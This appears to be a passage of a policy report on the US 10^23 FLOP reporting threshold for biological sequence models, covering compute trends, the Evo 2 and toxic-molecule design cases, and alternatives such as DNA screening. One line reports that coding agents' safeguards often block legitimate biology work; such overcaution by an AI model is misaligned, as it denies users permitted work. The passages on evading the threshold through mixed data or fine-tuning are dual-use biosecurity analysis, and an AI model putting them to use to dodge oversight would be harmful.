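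Distillation is also making the models cheaper to run. According to *Evo 2*, a retrospective Arc Institute published in March 2026, another group compressed the Evo 2 model into a version for studying how DNA folds inside a cell, cutting the time and memory needed by a factor of 500. That took about a year, but the smaller model replaces Evo 2 only for that kind of analysis.

### How fast compute budgets have grown

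If extra compute has yielded smaller and smaller gains, developers should have become less willing to pay for it. Epoch AI has collected data on 361 biology models and estimated the training compute of 163. It tracked the four models with the most compute at each date, treating language models of proteins or DNA separately from specialised models such as AlphaFold. The specialised models used about a tenth as much compute as the language models.

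Training compute for biological sequence models grew quickly until the early 2020s and then more slowly. The compute used for the largest protein language models has grown 3.7-fold a year since May 2021 (interval 2.0 to 6.0). For specialised models, it has grown 2.2-fold a year since May 2022 (interval 1.1 to 7.4). Epoch AI had earlier analysed about a hundred models and estimated overall growth of 8- to 10-fold a year.

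The slowdown is less certain than it appears from these figures. Tracking the top ten models instead of the top four lowers the rate for protein language models to 2.7-fold a year but raises it for specialised models to 4.3-fold. Epoch AI also compared its trend line with a straight line with no slowdown, which the data don't clearly rule out. Even after the apparent slowdown, compute for the largest protein language models has grown about as fast as compute for leading general models, which grows about fourfold a year.

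These budgets show only what developers chose to spend, which may depend on available funding or data as much as on the benefits of scale. No one appears to have published data tracking how quickly costs fall, either for an ordinary task such as predicting mutation effects or for a hazardous one.

### Two cases of design with little or borrowed compute

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) is a warning from researchers at a small American drug-discovery company about their own software. They had a program for designing medicines look for toxic molecules instead. In under six hours on the company's own server, it proposed 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic. Some were known chemical weapons, so at least some of the predictions were correct.

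The program designs small molecules and isn't a biological-sequence model, but the case shows how little compute some hazardous design work needs. An A100 chip running at full speed for six hours performs about 6.7 × 10^18 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the number used to train ESM-2. The server may have been faster or slower than an A100, and the figure excludes the earlier work of building the software. Still, the task already needed so little compute in 2022 that lower prices could hardly have made it more accessible.

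The usual reply is that a list of molecules isn't a weapon. The researchers didn't make any of them, and some of the predictions were probably wrong. Using the list would require choosing a candidate, obtaining controlled ingredients, and having the skill to make the substance safely. The software also depended on toxicity data that others had gathered in laboratories over many years. The study therefore shows that compute was not a barrier to finding candidates, but it provides little evidence about the cost of the later steps.

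The second case included laboratory tests. In 2025, scientists used the Arc Institute's genome models to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. They started from a small, well-studied phage with 11 genes and gave the models further training for the task. Of the 285 designs they tested, 16 produced working phages that stopped the intended bacteria from growing without affecting unrelated strains. Doctors might one day use such phages to treat antibiotic-resistant infections.

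Training the largest Evo 2 model took 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost about $1.6 million at the 2024 price that Heim and Koessler used. The developer has already paid for that training, and anyone can download the finished model for free, so the training cost doesn't limit who can use it. People have downloaded it more than 100,000 times. Most biology models are similarly open. Villalobos and Atanasov, who compiled Epoch AI's data, found that fewer than 3% had any safeguards against misuse, although the most capable ones tended to have more.

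Evo 2 is one of the models with a safeguard. Its developers excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from the training data, and the model's output for human virus proteins was effectively random. They caution that further training might weaken this protection. Even so, as with filtered language models, training compute alone doesn't reliably indicate how hazardous a model is.

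The phage project also shows how much work remained after the computing. About 94% of the tested designs failed, so the team had to synthesise and test roughly 18 genomes for each one that worked. They were specialists with a well-equipped laboratory, and they had chosen a virus that is harmless to people and easy to test on bacteria in a dish. Larger viruses would be harder to design and build, and testing whether one could harm people would be slow and unsafe. Better models could reduce the cost of synthesis and testing by raising the success rate, but even if half the designs worked, the team would still have to make and test two genomes for each success.

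## The 10^23 FLOP threshold for biological-sequence models

In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which set a reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The general threshold was a thousand times higher, at 10^26. Evo 2, released in February 2025, was trained with about 22 times the compute of the lower threshold, but the new administration had revoked the order in January.

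### What developers had to report

The order (Federal Register, 2023) required the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from companies developing "potential dual-use foundation models". Companies had to describe their current and planned training runs, who held the trained parameters, and how they protected both. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to get a model to do something harmful. Until the government published guidance on such tests, the reports had to include any that a company had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, or self-replication.

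The Commerce Department was to decide which models this covered and update the criteria regularly. In the meantime, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if trained "using primarily biological sequence data". The order didn't require a licence or oblige anyone to run the tests. Heim and Koessler expected companies to run them anyway, to avoid looking irresponsible to the regulator.

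The reporting section gives no reason for the lower figure. The simplest explanation is that sequence models take far less compute than chatbots, so a threshold of 10^26 would have missed all of them. Heim and Koessler write that both thresholds were designed to capture future models, and 10^23 was just above the 8.1 × 10^22 FLOP that Meta had used for ESM-2.

*Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the concern that someone might use biological design tools to design new pathogens or toxins, or to evade screening. That is a reason to monitor such models, but it doesn't explain why the threshold should be 10^23 FLOP rather than 10^22 or 10^24.

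The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model also fits sequence models badly. It requires broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters, and uses in a wide range of contexts. The largest ESM-2 model has 15 billion parameters and was trained only on protein sequences. The definition may not have mattered, since the interim criteria covered "any model" above the thresholds, but the developer of a narrow tool could have argued that the order didn't apply.

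### The proposed rule and the revocation

In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024). Every quarter, companies would notify BIS of any training run above 10^26 operations that they planned for the next six months, then answer its questions within 30 days. The draft regulation doesn't include the 10^23 threshold, but BIS wrote in the accompanying notes that sequence models above it "will be addressed in a separate survey".

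BIS expected the rule to affect at most 15 companies, all well-resourced technology firms. By contrast, Epoch AI's February 2026 survey, *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, found that universities produce the vast majority of publicly documented biology models. This may be why BIS wanted to handle these models separately.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) dates the revocation to January 2025 and argues that the order still set a precedent by showing that governments can administer reporting based on compute. It adds that nobody tested how accurate or complete the reports would be if companies tried to evade the rules. The precedent is weaker for sequence models because the detailed reporting procedure BIS proposed didn't cover them.

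Since then, US policy on AI and biology has mostly dealt with laboratories and DNA suppliers rather than model developers. Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* summarises the biosecurity provisions of the administration's 2025 plan. They would require federally funded institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, and would have CAISI evaluate leading AI systems for national security risks. None of the provisions it lists sets a compute threshold.

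The government also wants more biological data and scientific AI. The Action Plan proposes standards for biological training data and a programme to sequence the genomes of organisms on federal land. In November 2025, an executive order launched the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for scientific AI. According to LawAI, a legal research group, the order calls for a plan with "risk-based cybersecurity measures" for bringing in data from federally funded research and approved private partners.

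The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes two policies that followed in 2026. The White House released one of them, on high-risk life-sciences research, in July. It covers plans to create or modify certain dangerous agents that researchers have designed on a computer. It doesn't prohibit purely computational work, including developing models that could design such agents, unless the work involves an entity of concern, such as a country of concern.

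The other policy, released on 5 November, requires anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers and the sequences those customers order. The policy does not necessarily place duties on the developers of design tools.

By mid-November 2026, Congress had passed no law giving the government broad authority over AI in biology. Pending bills dealt with matters such as data standards, evaluation tools and threat assessments.

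Halstead explains in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that the EU's AI Act doesn't list such tools as high-risk, and that it's unclear whether they could count as general-purpose models. Even if they could, Evo 2 was trained with less than a quarter of the compute at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

### Which models crossed 10^23

In early 2024, Epoch AI compared sequence models with the new threshold and found one clearly above it, xTrimoPGLM-100B. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap had trained it on 768 A100 chips in the first half of 2023, so a model had already passed the threshold when Biden signed the order. Its developers were outside the United States, though, and the rule BIS later proposed covered only US persons and organisations.

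The table shows when the main models appeared and which side of the threshold they were on.

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^23? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaFold | 2020 | About 10^20 | No |
| ESM-2, largest version | 2022 | 8.1 × 10^22 | No |
| Galactica-120B | 2022 | Over 10^23 | Yes, but mostly text |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 2023 | About 6 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Evo 1 | 2024 | About 1.3 × 10^22 | No |
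| ESM3, largest version | 2024 | Probably about 1.1 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Evo 2, largest version | 2025 | 2.25 × 10^24 | Yes |

The compute figure for ESM3 is an inference. Halstead lists ESM3 as above the threshold, and Hopkins describes Evo 2 as double its size. Hopkins can't mean parameters, because ESM3 has 98 billion and Evo 2 has 40 billion. If Hopkins means compute, ESM3 took about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, half as much as Evo 2.

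ProGen3's largest version may belong on the list too. It has 46 billion parameters and was trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, which would have taken about 4.1 × 10^23 FLOP if every token passed through every parameter. If each token used less than about a quarter of the parameters, the total would be below the threshold.

Only three or four models trained mainly on sequences are known to have crossed 10^23 FLOP. There may be others, because Epoch AI's 2026 survey covers 1,196 models, mostly released since September 2024, but has compute estimates for only a small share of them. Those estimates range from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. Epoch also knows little about models that drug and biotechnology companies develop for their own use.

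In early 2024, Epoch AI counted over a dozen more models within a factor of ten below the threshold. It later estimated that the training compute of the largest protein language models was growing 3.7-fold per year. At that rate, a developer starting at 10^22 FLOP would cross the threshold in about 21 months.

Some of the most widely used tools stayed below the 10^23 FLOP threshold. One is ESM-2, the most popular starting point for new models in Epoch's survey. Of the 253 models that developers had fine-tuned from an existing one, 58 used a version of it.

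### How a fixed threshold goes out of date

Suppose that some hazardous capability needed exactly 10^23 FLOP in October 2023. If better methods reduce the requirement by a factor of r each year, then after t years it is:

compute needed = 10^23 / r^t

The table uses the two central estimates for language models, 3× and 6× a year, and a case with no improvement. The costs are based on Heim and Koessler's 2024 price of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, so they don't reflect any later fall in chip prices.

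| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed in October 2026 | Cost at the 2024 price | Time for a fall from 10^26 to 10^23 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10^23 FLOP | $70,000 | Never |
| 3× | 3.7 × 10^21 FLOP | $2,600 | 6.3 years |
| 6× | 4.6 × 10^20 FLOP | $320 | 3.9 years |

A single A100 chip running at full speed would take about ten years to perform 10^23 operations, about 20 weeks for 3.7 × 10^21 and about two and a half weeks for 4.6 × 10^20. Real training runs cost more because chips rarely run at full speed and developers also pay for staff and failed experiments. Epoch AI's 2026 survey puts the cost of a 10^24 FLOP run in the "high millions of dollars", roughly ten times what Heim and Koessler's price implies. Even at ten times the price, a small laboratory could afford the 2026 figures in the table.

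The last column covers a capability that first appears in a general model trained with 10^26 FLOP. Developers could reproduce it with 10^23 FLOP after 6.3 years if the compute required falls 3× a year, or after 3.9 years if it falls 6× a year. The order would still not have required them to report the 10^23 FLOP model, because the lower threshold applied only to models trained mainly on biological sequences.

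If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, the Commerce Department would have had to lower its threshold to 3.7 × 10^21 FLOP by October 2026 to keep covering the same capability. The lower threshold would have covered ESM-2, Evo 1 and many other models from universities and companies. A threshold left at 10^23 FLOP would also have covered more models over time as training runs grew, but only because of their size, and it would have missed smaller models with the original capability.

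Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could set a threshold about ten times lower than they currently need, to allow for future improvements in post-training. General efficiency gains of 3× a year would alone use up that margin in about two years.

All these calculations assume that sequence models become cheaper at the same rate as language models, which may be wrong. Epoch AI concludes in its 2026 survey that data limits biological models more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for capabilities related to misuse.

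Where data is the main constraint, the compute needed could stay the same for years and then fall suddenly when a laboratory publishes a new dataset. Rates from language models apply more plausibly to generating long DNA sequences, where extra compute seems to have helped more.

The table shows how quickly the threshold would go out of date if it was well placed to begin with. Nobody has shown that any hazardous biological capability first appears at 10^23 FLOP, and the program that proposed toxic molecules in 2022 needed only a company server.

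### Mixed data, small tools and agents

The order didn't define "primarily", the word that determined whether a model's threshold was 10^23 or 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI took it to mean a majority of the training data. On that reading, the order probably didn't cover Galactica, a language model trained mostly on text but also on large biological databases. Halstead nevertheless counts Galactica among the models above the 10^23 threshold.

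Epoch calculated how much biological data a general model could train on without that data becoming the majority. The 7 billion known protein sequences average about 200 amino acids each, or 1.4 trillion tokens in total. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP typically learns from around 10 trillion tokens, so its training data could include every known protein sequence and still be less than 15% biological. Epoch warns that such a model might match or exceed smaller models that developers had to report.

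A developer could avoid the duty to report by using more compute. Training a 40-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion protein tokens takes about 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the threshold. Adding 1.5 trillion tokens of ordinary text raises the total to 7 × 10^23 FLOP, but sequences would then be a minority of the data, so the threshold would be 10^26 instead.

The result also depends on how regulators measure the biological share of the training data. An amino-acid token is one letter, while an English token averages about four. A model trained on equal numbers of each would be half biological by tokens but only a fifth biological by letters.

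Fine-tuning raises a similar problem. The order counted the compute used to train a model but didn't say whether a fine-tuned model's total includes the compute used to train the original. If it doesn't, nearly every adapted version of Evo 2 would be below the threshold, including any that a developer had trained further on the viruses that Arc left out. A regulator could fix this by counting the original training too, but then a student who adapted Evo 2 for a harmless project would also have to report.

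The bigger weakness is that many capable tools are small. A protein model with 1 billion parameters would need about 17 trillion training tokens to reach 10^23 FLOP, or twelve passes through every known protein. Models of about that size have tended to predict the effects of mutations best, so the threshold would have missed some of the best tools for this task while catching larger, less accurate ones. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* finds that specialised models still beat large general ones at predicting gene activity and identifying the mutations that change it, though fine-tuning may close the gap.

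Small tools have been hard for beginners to use because they require knowledge of both biology and programming. Halstead expects general AI systems to reduce this difficulty by choosing a tool, running it and explaining the results in plain language. NTI reports that coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have already made computational biology more accessible, although their safeguards often block legitimate work.

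A threshold that counts each model's compute separately doesn't capture such a combination. Reflection's Beam model took roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for its main training run, well below the general threshold. If Beam operated a design tool trained with 10^20 FLOP, the order would have required no report on either, unless Beam's later training was enormous. The cost of the combined capability could also fall at the general rate even if the biological tool never became cheaper to train, because the improvement would come from the agent.

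It's unclear how useful the reports would have been for models above the threshold. Testing a chatbot usually means checking whether it reveals what experts already know, but Halstead points out that testing a design tool could create new dangerous information, and that confirming a design works could require an unsafe experiment. Reports on how companies protect their models' parameters are also of little use for a model like Evo 2, which anyone can download.

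### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter that lets regulators leave small projects alone and use evaluations to decide whether the remaining models need safeguards. The paperwork isn't a heavy burden either, since BIS estimated that its general rule would take all the companies combined 5,000 hours a year.

Heim and Koessler add two conditions for a threshold in a specialised field: more compute has to mean more risk, and the number of developers above the threshold has to be manageable. The 10^23 threshold easily meets the second condition because only a few known models exceed it. It does much worse on the link between compute and risk, which is partly why Heim and Koessler are unsure about thresholds for narrow tools. They think a threshold could make sense for broader models such as ESM3, which work more like language models, but note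 that little research exists on how those models improve with scale.

Later evidence supports treating the two groups differently. Scale has helped most with generating proteins and DNA. Evo 2, which is above the threshold, is the kind of genome model that scientists used to design working bacteriophages. A threshold of 10^23 FLOP would have drawn the government's attention to Evo 2 before its release.

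Missing a dangerous model is a much worse error for a first filter than including a harmless one, because evaluators can clear the harmless model later but will never see the dangerous one. The 10^23 threshold was therefore a reasonable way to notice the largest sequence models but a poor way to find hazardous tools. Hopkins proposes that CAISI use compute as one of several criteria for choosing which biological models to evaluate, along with their training data, generality, autonomy, and how well they work with other models.

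### Alternatives to a compute threshold

A government could classify tools by what they do instead of counting operations. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) took this approach in their 2025 *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools*. Epoch AI adapted the index's categories for the 2026 survey, which has separate categories for tools that engineer proteins, tools that design viral vectors, and tools that predict the properties of pathogens, among others. A small model that predicts how easily a virus spreads would then get more attention than a large one that designs industrial enzymes.

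Halstead suggests that governments draw up a confidential list of dangerous capabilities, estimate how much risk each would create, and regularly check published research for tools that have them. This requires no new experiments, so it's safer than testing the tools directly. It also doesn't depend on how much compute a tool took to train, so falling training costs wouldn't make the list obsolete.

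The work would be considerable but feasible. Epoch started with about 34,000 papers and used language models to narrow them down to 1,196 biology models. Researchers then reviewed 72 of those by hand. Governments would have to do most of the risk assessment themselves, since only 2.5% of the models had a documented risk assessment from before release. The main drawback is that developers may already have released a dangerous tool by the time a government reads about it, whereas a compute threshold can trigger a report before training starts.

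Controls on sensitive data could work earlier. Leaving viral sequences out of the training data weakened both Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3 on tasks involving viruses. Viral proteins make up only about 2% of the entries in UniProtKB, a major protein database, and only some come from known pathogens, so restrictions could leave most biological research unaffected. Hopkins describes tiers of access, from open to accredited users only. GISAID, an international database of influenza sequences, already checks its users' identities.

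Restricting a dataset doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded, so restrictions work better for new datasets, such as measurements of how mutations affect a virus's ability to spread. They may also achieve little if models can learn nearly as much from unrestricted data, including data on distant relatives of the restricted viruses. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* raises this possibility because organisms share ancestry, so a model trained on one group may acquire skills that transfer to another.

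Screening DNA orders happens after a sequence has been designed. Whatever design tool someone used, they still need physical DNA, and a supplier can refuse the order. Halstead wants screening to be mandatory for all virus research. The November 2026 policy covers recipients of federal life-sciences funding, but not private companies and foundations that don't take it. Earlier that year, a group that included AI companies and some members of the gene-synthesis industry's consortium asked Congress to make screening mandatory.

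Screening can stop a dangerous sequence whether the model that designed it was trained with 10^20 or 10^25 FLOP, but only if suppliers recognise the danger. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US standards agency NIST has warned that current screening tools might not detect new sequences designed with AI. Suppliers will therefore have to improve their screening as design tools improve, even if those tools stop becoming cheaper to train.
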